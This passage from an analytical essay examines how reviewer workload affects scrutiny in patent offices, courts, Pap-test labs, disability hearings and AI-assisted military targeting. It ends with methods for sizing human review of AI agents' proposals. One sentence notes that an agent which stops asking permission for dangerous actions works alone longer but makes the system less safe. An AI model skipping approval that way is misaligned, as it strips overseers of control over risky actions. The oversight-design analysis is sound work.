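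The Second Circuit had been short of judges a few years earlier, which provides a second test. By spring 1998, five of its 13 seats were vacant, and the Senate was holding up the replacements. Reversals fell as vacancies increased and recovered after four new judges arrived later that year. Political change on the court is unlikely to explain this, because both the departures and the appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents. Huang shows the drop in reversals in graphs but does not estimate its size.

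Only two courts were flooded with cases, so another change that affected both could have contributed to the fall. Huang's data also do not identify individual judges or show how it happened. Judges may have read less, relied more on staff, or put off difficult cases.

It is also unclear whether the courts made more mistakes, and only an independent rereading of the cases could settle that. If all the earlier reversals were correct, the busier courts left about four wrong rulings in place for every 100 appeals. But Huang points out that appeals judges' main advantage over trial judges is more time to think. Once they lose that time, leaving the trial judge's ruling alone may sometimes be the better choice.

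Lawyers would struggle to notice such a change from published opinions, because a court can keep citing the same legal standard for reversing a trial judge while applying it less strictly. The Supreme Court mostly looks for differences in the rules lower courts state, so it would probably miss a difference that came only from workload.

Judges' own impressions are also unreliable. Richard Posner, who later sharply criticised the immigration courts, wrote in 1996 that heavy caseloads had probably made appeals courts more deferential. Ten years later he thought the courts had absorbed the extra work "relatively painlessly" and had no impression that quality had fallen.

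### Lighter caseloads in Israel

If overload changes decisions, reducing the workload should reverse the effect. In 2012, Israel tried holding court hearings in the evening and appointed six senior registrars, who can decide smaller civil cases, to two of its six magistrates' court districts. Officials chose the districts because their courthouses were in convenient city locations and already had guards in the evening. The registrars took over some of the work, so civil cases per judge fell by 12% in one district and 16% in the other.

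Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, analysed 1,925 small claims, comparing those that ended in 2011 with those that ended in 2014. The new registrars had decided none of them. People bring these claims without lawyers, and the courts assign them randomly, so judges could not choose the interesting ones.

| | Districts with new staff, 2011 | Same districts, 2014 | Other districts, 2011 | Other districts, 2014 |
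|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Case settled | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Average length of judgment, in pages | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Plaintiff won everything | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Share of the claimed sum recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

Judges with fewer cases evidently put more work into each claim, and plaintiffs recovered more money. How long cases took did not change significantly.

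Engel and Weinshall suggest that ruling for a plaintiff takes more effort, since the plaintiff has to prove the claim, and that overloaded judges prefer to leave things as they are. This explanation does not quite fit their results, because the chance that a plaintiff would win at least something did not change significantly. The extra time seems mainly to have turned partial wins into full ones, so overloaded judges may have favoured a compromise over rejecting the claim. Engel and Weinshall also suggest that judges expect fewer appeals when both sides get something. But losing parties appeal little more than 1% of small claims, so avoiding appeals seems a weak motive.

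The effects are surprisingly large. The share of decisions on the merits doubled, although a 12% to 16% cut in cases gives a judge at most about a fifth more time per case. Perhaps judges gave small claims more than their share of the extra time, or something else changed in those districts between 2011 and 2014. The sample covers only one year before the change, so it cannot show whether the districts were already on different trends. The result for witnesses disappeared after adjusting for the type of case, and the result for settlements was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test allowing for similarities within districts.

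As in the American appeals courts, nobody checked whether the new outcomes were more accurate. A judge who hears witnesses and explains the decision has probably reviewed the claim better than one who does neither, but a larger award is not necessarily more accurate.

### Comparing the effects

The next table puts the three changes side by side. The patent figure is a rough estimate based on the overall grant rate.

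| | Change in workload | Change in decisions | Easier course for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Half the time per application | A quarter to two-fifths fewer refusals | Grant the patent |
| Appeals judges | Over 40% more cases | About 30% to 40% fewer reversals | Leave the ruling alone |
| Israeli judges | 12% to 16% fewer cases | Full wins for plaintiffs nearly tripled | Encourage a settlement or compromise |

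If an immigration appeal takes as long as any other, 40% more cases leave about 29% less time for each. On that assumption, the American effects are broadly similar in size, because reviewers intervened less often by roughly the same proportion as their time fell. The Israeli effect is very different in size from both, which is another reason to doubt its exact size. The patent study deserves the most weight because it follows thousands of examiners through several cuts in their time per case and includes a check on quality.

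In the first two cases, pressure made reviewers more likely to approve because approval took less work. An examiner needs almost no justification to grant a patent but must write out the reasons for refusing one. The appeals judge Ruggero Aldisert warned that courts might uphold some rulings because a reversal requires a researched opinion. The Israeli judges had no proposal to approve, and pressure seems to have made them more likely to end cases quickly instead.

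Other studies that Engel and Weinshall cite have more mixed results. In 2006, Johnson found no significant link between judges' caseloads and their sentences in Pennsylvania. But Best and Tiede found in 2015 that busy federal judges were less likely to go below the sentencing guidelines, so defendants spent longer in prison. Norris found in 2018 that judges ruled less consistently when caseloads were high, which an average sentence could hide. Johnson's and Best and Tiede's results could also reflect differences between busy and quiet courts.

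A shortage of judges can also change how prosecutors act. According to a 2016 study by Yang, prosecutors dropped more cases and offered better plea deals when judgeships were vacant. Some defendants therefore benefited from an overloaded court before any judge had reviewed their case.

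## Approving military strikes

Militaries seldom release records of how they approve strikes, unlike patent offices and courts, whose records researchers can study. Outsiders rely on leaks, anonymous officers, official statements and counts of targets. An anonymous officer may have seen only one unit's work, and an army has an interest in describing its procedures favourably. A count of strikes shows the pace but not how closely anyone examined each target or how many targets reviewers refused. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims about Israel's targeting software without full access to it.

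### Weeks of review for one name

Under President Barack Obama, the United States used drones to kill suspected terrorists in Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, based on leaked slides from a Pentagon study, describes how the military approved targets there in 2011 and 2012. Intelligence staff built a case against a named person and summarised it on a "baseball card". The card went to the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary, senior security officials and finally the president.

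Obama approved targets rather than individual strikes. Once he approved a target, forces had 60 days to attack it, but they still needed the agreement of the regional command, the US ambassador and the CIA's station chief in the country. At the end of June 2012, there were 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia.

*A Response to the “Drone Papers”* (Klein, 2015) reports that approving a proposed operation took 79 days on average, or 58 without the slowest case. The fastest approval took 27 days, and officials refused four of the 24 proposals. Klein sees this as careful, individual review. The slides behind these figures were an internal assessment from the viewpoint of people who found the process an obstacle and so had little reason to exaggerate its strictness. The refusals are better evidence for Klein's view than the 58-day average, which includes any time a file spent waiting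 for review.

US drones still killed the wrong people. In October 2011, a strike killed Abdulrahman Awlaki, a 16-year-old US citizen, while he ate dinner with his cousins. In September 2012, a strike in Yemen killed 12 civilians and no known militants. In January 2015, a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, after what the White House called near-continuous surveillance.

Some strikes did not go through the process in the slides. The CIA reportedly had its own list, and officials also allowed attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour looked suspicious. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 54 US attacks in Yemen in 2011 and 2012, which killed at least 293 people, including 55 civilians.

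A long chain of approval also offers little protection against bad intelligence, because everyone in it relies on much the same information. If analysts have linked a phone to the wrong man, the sixth official to read the card is little more likely to notice the mistake than the first. In Iraq and Afghanistan, mistaken identification accounted for 70% of the cases in which strikes caused unintended harm, according to research that The Intercept cites.

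Even with so few targets, there was some time pressure. Analysts had to rebuild the case from the start if the 60 days ran out, and a former special operations officer said this could create pressure to shoot before the approval expired.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel's military reportedly approved targets much faster after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The main source is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on their resemblance to known militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

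In earlier wars, officers had to cross-check the evidence against a person before approving an attack on their home, and only a few dozen senior militants could be targeted this way. After October 7, the army decided to target junior members too. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that it had identified 90% of them correctly. The officers said that from then on they could act on Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind it.

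A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., reported spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. For suspected junior militants, the only check on Lavender's choice was whether the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. described having "zero added value as a human" beyond providing a stamp of approval.

Checking 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. Like the signing of the mortgage affidavits, the check was short mainly because the procedure required so little, though B. may have had many other duties. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, so spending longer confirming that the target was male would not have caught them.

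The number of people to review did influence the choice of procedure. Another officer argued that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 people in about a month at 20 minutes each, but would have needed six months at two hours each. The army had created much of that workload by adding junior militants to the list.

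If 10% of the whole list was wrong, it contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The true number could be higher, because the sample tested the software at only one setting. B. said that officers lowered the threshold for attack on days when they did not have enough targets. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broadened, the software also began to mark police and civil defence workers.

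B. nevertheless trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a reviewer's judgment, but that is a poor reason to skip checking whether a phone still belongs to the same man.

### Israel's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called the system in question simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF also said its directives require analysts to verify targets independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm for each target separately.

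The Guardian ran its own story, *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the story does not independently confirm their claims.

Other evidence contradicts part of the denial. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the commander of a military data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The commander said that staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of the software, but not their claim that little checking followed.

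Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that the IDF describes how its staff should use the software, while the officers describe what they did in practice. This is plausible, but the accounts still conflict over the instructions themselves. Abraham's sources said the army had told them they did not need to check further, while the IDF says its directives require an independent examination. Approval logs showing when each officer opened and approved a target, and what they looked at, would help settle this.

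Elliott also argues that the pace of the first strikes made careful legal review implausible. Israel's air force reported hitting 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. But at that rate, each lawyer would have nearly 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review.

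These strikes provide little evidence about Lavender because they came before the army reportedly let officers rely on its list. Staff had probably also examined some of the targets before the war.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day.

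The military used Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that AI models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images with a yellow box. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike without leaving the program. CSIS describes the first day's pace as ten times what was possible before Maven.

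Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could cut processes lasting hours or even days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The statement does not cover how long people take to make these decisions or what they examine.

Suppose each of the first 1,000 targets needed a 20-minute review. That would take about 333 hours of work, or 42 people working eight hours each. Without knowing the number of reviewers, it is impossible to work out how long they had for each target:

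| Reviewers, each working eight hours | Average time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 10 minutes |
| 42 | 20 minutes |
| 200 | 1 hour 36 minutes |

If three people had to examine every target, each would have a third of that time. The military may also have approved many of the first day's targets before the war began, which would have allowed much longer reviews.

US Army exercises suggest that the number of reviewers could be small. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped that units could eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per target. But the Army may have meant to divide the work among several teams, and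 nobody has published the staffing for the Iran campaign.

Staff can work faster without reducing scrutiny. Drew Cukor, the retired officer who founded the Maven project, said that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Software that collects the data could therefore leave far more time for analysis, unless the military also cuts staff. By Cukor's rough estimate, 2,000 people would have done as much analysis as 60 people doing only analysis. A team of 20 could do only a third as much, even if it spent all its time on analysis. Maven's AI also does some of the analysis, so its errors matter too. CSIS suggests that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing their quality, but gives no error rates.

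### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

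The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon began an investigation in March but did not promptly publish the results. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises them as flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The officials named AI as one of several causes, although Erfan's title makes it sound like the only one.

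A Chinese account of the US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at the command running the campaign had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

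If that account is right, some staff took the lack of a warning from the software as evidence that the record was sound, which is a form of automation bias. More time to reread the same record would not have helped them, but time to check recent images might have. Nobody has said publicly how long anyone spent approving this target, so the case does not show that the number of targets caused the mistake. Careful review of fewer targets has also failed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

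### Earlier use of Maven

Maven's AI had reached US forces in Somalia, Iraq and Syria by December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a November analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the AI's introduction. The Intercept also published the analysis, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

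This does not show that Maven caused the rise. The number of strikes it assisted is still classified, and more strikes or looser rules could also have led to more deaths. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's AI detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians. If he was telling the truth, the AI correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging who was inside. The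 commander made that judgment during a raid, when a single extra detection may have created pressure to decide quickly.

### Stale information and permissive rules

A target can also stop being valid after a careful approval. Abraham reports that bombs sometimes hit a home when the intended target was no longer there, because officers had not checked again. A longer review the day before would not have prevented this. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel's military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which can mislead reviewers even when they have few targets to review.

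Limits on civilian deaths can matter more than mistakes in identifying targets. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF denies that it sets such limits by category. If the limit was 15, 100 strikes could kill 1,500 civilians without breaking it, even if every target was a militant. Lowering the limit to five would prevent up to 1,000 of those deaths. By comparison, if the limit stayed at 15 and ten of the 100 targets were wrong, a review that caught five of them would save at most about 80 people.

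B. said the army lowered the limit to five after the first week. Officers then found it much harder to attack, because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised the limit again.

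## How many decisions a person can review in a day

Few institutions set a *cap* on how many decisions one person may review in a day. Federal rules impose one on US laboratories that read Pap tests, but managers elsewhere are more likely to set a *quota*, the minimum a reviewer must complete. A cap protects the time available for each case, while a quota can reduce it. *Reviewer capacity* is a separate measure, the largest number of items a reviewer can handle in a period while keeping the catch rate above a stated level.

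### One hundred slides a day

A Pap test looks for cervical cancer and the changes that come before it. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, examines a sample of the patient's cells on a glass slide. If the cells look normal, usually nobody else checks the slide, so a mistake can leave a cancer untreated.

US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, allow one person to screen at most 100 cytology slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories that employ them. The 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, or 4.8 minutes per slide, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. Laboratories must not use the cap as a performance target. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the cases that person called negative, and reassess it at least every six months.

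Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, traces the limit of 100 slides a day to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about women harmed by false negative results. Some of the laboratories involved had workloads of about 200 slides a day or more. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the cap followed in 1993. Birdsong says there was "no robust data" behind the number, but that some limit was clearly needed.

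The cap also predates the software that many laboratories now use. The software selects 22 small areas of each slide, and the cytotechnologist examines the whole slide only if one of them looks abnormal. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected areas and as one and a half if they also examine the whole slide, so the cap allows up to 200 slides a day. Nobody in the manufacturer's trial examined that many in a day. The highest average, 230, was the manufacturer's eight-hour projection for someone who screened for less than five hours a day.

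Elsheikh (2012), who chaired a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, objected that this ignores breaks and fatigue. Elsheikh also showed that at 200 slides a day, a reviewer has 144 seconds per slide but spends 91 of them handling the slide and using the computer, which leaves 53 seconds for looking. At 100 slides a day, 197 seconds would be left, so doubling the number of slides cuts the looking time per slide by almost three-quarters.

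The task force recommended that laboratories using the software average no more than 70 slides a day per person, with at most seven hours of screening and compulsory breaks. The cytotechnologists' own society, ASCT, agreed in its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) that 70 might be more appropriate. Its members have an interest in lighter workloads, but they also know the job. British guidance from the NHS Cervical Screening Programme allows up to five hours of microscope work a day if the laboratory continuously monitors performance.

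New York caps Pap slide review at 80 slides a day, or 96 with the laboratory director's written approval. The state's August 2026 proposal would end that exception and apparently raise the ordinary cap to 100 (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026).

### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested faster screening in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010). Three cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them for about 15% more. Other staff rechecked every slide. The table shows the number of slides per day and the share each person reported as abnormal.

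| | Usual pace | As fast as felt safe | Asked for 15% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologist 1 | 79 slides, 10.4% | 87 slides, 12.1% | 110 slides, 9.8% |
| Cytotechnologist 2 | 87 slides, 9.0% | 100 slides, 8.0% | 118 slides, 7.8% |
| Cytotechnologist 3 | 98 slides, 11.7% | 121 slides, 8.2% | 128 slides, 8.5% |

The average time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. According to the paper, the overall share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, although its counts for the three people give 8.6%. Rechecks showed that the cytotechnologists had missed 3.8% of abnormal slides at first and 7.0% at the end.

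That increase in misses could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Rechecking finds only about 30% of missed slides, so Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled the number of misses and reported a much more statistically significant result. Tripling gives a better estimate of the true miss rates, about 11% and 21%, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, because nobody observed the extra misses.

In interviews afterwards, the cytotechnologists said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. They did not think they could keep up the pace. The researchers had told them the higher numbers were not a quota, but the cytotechnologists treated the numbers as one, and two of them used a timer.

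Under the official counting method, the usual pace was about 66 slides a day and the fastest about 83. All of the loss in accuracy therefore occurred below the legal cap of 100, and the task force's figure of 70 is close to the pace at which these people worked comfortably. Elsheikh describes a second experiment, with three other cytotechnologists and different software, in which the share of abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5% as the daily load rose from 77 slides to 114. The two experiments tested six people in total, which is enough to cast doubt on a cap of 100 but too few to show that 70 is safer than 75.

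### Five hundred disability cases a year

If the US Social Security Administration (SSA) refuses someone disability benefits, that person can ask for a hearing before one of its administrative law judges. From 1969 to 1973, these judges each decided about 114 to 144 cases a year, according to Lubbers. In 2007 the SSA told full-time judges to complete 500 to 700 a year.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), from Congress's audit office, found no record of how the SSA had chosen those numbers. Officials said they had looked at past data and that most judges were already completing 500. The data show that 34% to 43% of all judges had done so in the previous three years, although that count includes judges who worked only part of the year. The SSA has never formally reassessed the range, while the average case file has grown to five times its earlier size.

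A judge who works 2,000 hours a year has four hours for each of 500 cases, or less than three for each of 700. In that time the judge has to review the file, hold the hearing and reach a decision, although other staff write most decisions. In GAO's survey of six offices, 47 of 54 judges said the expected number of cases was too high.

The SSA called the range an expectation, but the judges' union called it an illegal quota in a lawsuit described in BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013). Judges who fell short of the lower figure could face anything from an informal talk to formal discipline, and could lose permission to work from home, so it worked much like a quota. The immigration courts' 700-case requirement was more explicitly a quota. Three other agencies with many such judges set no case numbers for individual judges, and the Department of Labor told GAO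 that its cases vary too much to make such numbers practical.

The union also said that the pressure led judges to approve weak claims. "The easy way out is to pay the case," its president told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, because an award needs a much shorter explanation. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017) cites SSA estimates that drafting a sound decision takes about four hours if it fully favours the claimant and eight if it does not.

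*Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2014) examined 44 judges who, in at least two years, had completed 700 or more cases and granted at least 85% of claims. The auditors estimated that 38 of 275 sampled awards, or 14%, should have been refused. In a separate quality check, reviewers sent back 32% of these judges' awards, compared with 17% for all judges. But the auditors chose the 44 for their high approval rates as well as their speed, so equally fast judges who refused more claims would have been a better test of whether speed caused the errors.

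Another comparison gives the union's account some support. In 2016, eight of the 12 judges with the highest approval rates completed more cases than their colleagues' average. In 2023, when the SSA set no minimum and judges averaged 301 cases, only three of that year's 12 did, according to the figures in SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). These groups are small, and the 12 judges were not the same people in both years.

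The SSA has also capped judges' caseloads. In 2010 one judge completed 3,620 cases, or one every 33 minutes. From 2012 managers assigned each judge at most 1,200 new cases a year, and by 2015 they had lowered the cap to 760. For some years, judges had both a minimum of 500 and a maximum not far above it. According to GAO, by August 2024 the SSA still considered 500 to 700 reasonable but was not holding judges to that range because it had too few cases to schedule. A 2022 agreement with the union sets a more precise limit, on how many potentially complex cases a judge can have in one day.

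### Reading speeds for code

Advice for programmers who review each other's code usually covers speed rather than the number of reviews per day. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), based on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, recommends reading no more than 400 lines at a time, staying below 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. At 400 lines an hour, a 200-line change takes half an hour.

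Unlike a daily cap, a speed limit adjusts for the size of the case. But Cohen's study counted the defects that reviewers reported and had no measure of how many they missed, and its publisher sold code review software. Also, 200 lines that control payments may need far more review time than 200 lines that set the colours of a web page.

### Dividing the day by the time per case

An organisation without a ready-made limit has to estimate its own. Suppose its software produces 2,000 consequential proposals a day, such as payments or changes to live systems, and ten reviewers must approve or reject them. The simplest method is a time budget:

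reviews per day = minutes available for reviewing / minutes per review

A reviewer might have 360 minutes a day to review cases after breaks, meetings and email. They could get through 1,080 cases at 20 seconds each, the reported pace of one officer approving targets in Gaza. That falls to 120 at three minutes each, about the median review time for a Utah search warrant, and to 12 at 30 minutes each.

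Each of the ten reviewers has 200 proposals to review in a six-hour day, or 108 seconds for each. If opening the file and recording the decision take a minute, 48 seconds remain to think about the proposal. If each proposal needs 15 minutes, one reviewer can handle 24 a day and the organisation needs 84 reviewers. With 84, there would be almost no slack, so a backlog from one busy day would be slow to clear. Leaving 15% of reviewers' time free would take 99 reviewers.

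The method depends on an accurate figure for how long a proper review takes. It would be better to get this by timing people who catch planted errors at an acceptable rate than by timing the current staff, who may already be rushing. The figure should be an average, since a median can mislead badly. If nine in ten proposals take one minute and the tenth takes 30, the median is one minute but the average is 3.9. A manager who used the median would expect 360 reviews a day from someone who can do 92.

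### Counting the agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have asked how many machines one person can control. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood called this number *fan-out* in a 2004 paper. One common version of the formula is

fan-out = (time a machine can work alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs a decision that takes the reviewer three minutes. While the reviewer deals with one agent, nine others can be working, so one reviewer can handle ten agents, a number known as the fan-out.

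This estimate is too optimistic, because agents seldom need attention exactly when the operator is free. Mary Cummings and a colleague, who studied drone operators, added the time a machine spends waiting to the time each intervention takes. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has to work out what this one was doing, or has not noticed that it needs help. In their 2008 simulation, including these delays cut the estimated fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

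If each agent in the example waits six minutes, the fan-out drops from ten to four. Suppose agents like these produce the organisation's 2,000 proposals in six hours. Without waiting, each agent would submit 12 proposals, so the organisation would need about 167 agents and 17 reviewers. With waiting, each would submit only ten, so it would need 200 agents and 50 reviewers.

An organisation can get the three times from its logs. Fan-out is most useful where a delay does harm, as with a drone running out of fuel, and matters less for a loan file that can wait until tomorrow. It also doesn't measure whether the reviewer's decisions are right. An agent that stops asking permission for dangerous actions can work alone for longer, which raises the fan-out but makes the system less safe.

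### Finding the load at which the catch rate drops

Elsheikh and colleagues' experiment points to a more direct way to measure reviewer capacity. The organisation runs the caseload test suggested for banks and plots the catch rate on probes against the randomly assigned daily load. Capacity is the highest load at which the catch rate still meets the target.

The number of probes needed at each load is roughly

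probes = 3.84 × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / margin²

Estimating a catch rate near 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 probes. Doing this for four review loads takes about 560, and more if reviewers differ a lot.

Collecting enough results from probes, the test items planted among the real ones, can be slow. If 1% of the items are probes, ten reviewers who each handle 200 items a day will see 140 probes in seven working days. If they each handle 25 items a day, they will need 56 working days. Planting more probes would speed this up but would probably inflate the catch rate, as it did in the laboratory.

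This rough estimate keeps the earlier assumption that each minute with a file adds an independent clue with a d′ of 1, and also assumes that reviewers make mistakes equally often on good and bad proposals. A reviewer would then catch about 75% of the bad proposals when reviewing 200 a day, and 90% when reviewing about 55 a day. To catch 90% while examining every proposal, the organisation would need 37 reviewers.

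This is the best of the four methods for checking whether reviewers are doing their job, but it has the usual limitations of probes, and the organisation still has to track wrong refusals. Group results may also not apply to every member. In the Pap test experiment, the first cytotechnologist's findings barely changed at 110 slides a day, while the third was already reporting far fewer abnormal slides at 121. This is a good reason to set personal limits, as the federal rule does.

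### Weighing the harm of adding another case

The methods so far take it for granted that someone should review every proposal. An expected-loss calculation asks how many the reviewers should see at all. Each added case is a chance to catch something, but it also leaves less attention for the others. The organisation should keep adding cases, starting with the riskiest, for as long as this reduces

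expected loss = missed bad items × cost of a miss + wrong refusals × cost of a wrong refusal

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 proposals are bad, and approving a bad one does 50 times as much harm as refusing a good one. Software ranks the proposals by risk, placing 12 of the bad ones in the top 240, 16 in the top 600 and 18 in the top 1,200. The ten reviewers' accuracy depends on time as in the previous example. The last column counts the harm from refusing one good proposal as 1.

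| Proposals reviewed | Minutes each | Bad ones caught | Bad ones let through | Good ones refused | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 6 | 422 |
| 600 | 6 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 64 | 353 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 228 | 502 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 497 | 749 |

Of these four choices, 600 is best. Going from 600 to 1,200 catches only 0.3 more bad proposals a day but blocks 164 more good ones. If reviewers tire with each case, as in Turan's model, they would have another reason to stop early.

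The answer depends heavily on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong refusal. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad, reviewing all 2,000 would be best, even at 108 seconds each. Turan also had to set penalties, and chose 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for bothering the reviewer needlessly. Escalating almost everything then gave the lowest penalty, assuming a reviewer who never made a mistake. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change that result.

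The calculation also needs the base rate, the accuracy of the risk ranking and the catch rate at each review load. Few organisations have all of these, but rough guesses can still show which unknown is most worth measuring.

### Choices for an organisation with ten reviewers

Filtering gives the reviewers more time for the riskiest proposals, but its value depends on how well the software ranks proposals by risk. If the software ranked no better than chance, the 600 proposals it selected would contain six bad ones instead of 16, and the reviewers would catch about five. They could test the ranking by also checking some of the 1,400 proposals the software passed. If the ranking is as good as in the example, those contain four bad proposals. A random check of 50 a day would include a bad one only about every seven working days, so the reviewers might not notice for weeks if the filter suddenly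 got worse.

Random sampling by itself protects very little. If the ten reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of 240 randomly chosen proposals a day, they would see about 2.4 of the 20 bad ones, and nearly 18 would go through. But in a week they would check 1,200 proposals, enough to estimate that roughly 0.5% to 1.7% of all proposals are bad. That estimate is useful if the organisation can undo mistakes afterwards or correct the software that makes them, but sampling is a poor safeguard for payments that nobody can recover.

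**Approving plans** helps when many proposals belong to the same piece of work. If each plan covers ten steps, the reviewers have 200 plans and 18 minutes for each. They can consider whether the whole task makes sense, which is hard to judge from a single step. However, they will miss any danger that appears only in the details. If half of the bad steps are recognisable from the plan, even perfect reviewers would catch only ten of the 20, fewer than with the filter.

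The organisation could combine these approaches. Twelve minutes for each plan would use 2,400 of the team's 3,600 minutes. The remaining 1,200 would cover 15-minute reviews of the 80 riskiest steps, or of 70 risky steps and ten random ones. Whether this works better than filtering alone depends on whether bad proposals tend to be detectable in the plans or only in the steps. The team could test this by putting probes in both.

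### Times per decision in practice

The next table lists reported and measured times per decision, and how many decisions would fit into 360 minutes. The figures for pharmacists and disability judges are calculated from their workloads.

| Decision | Time | Number in 360 minutes | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance denial at Cigna | 1.2 seconds | 18,000 | Error rate unknown |
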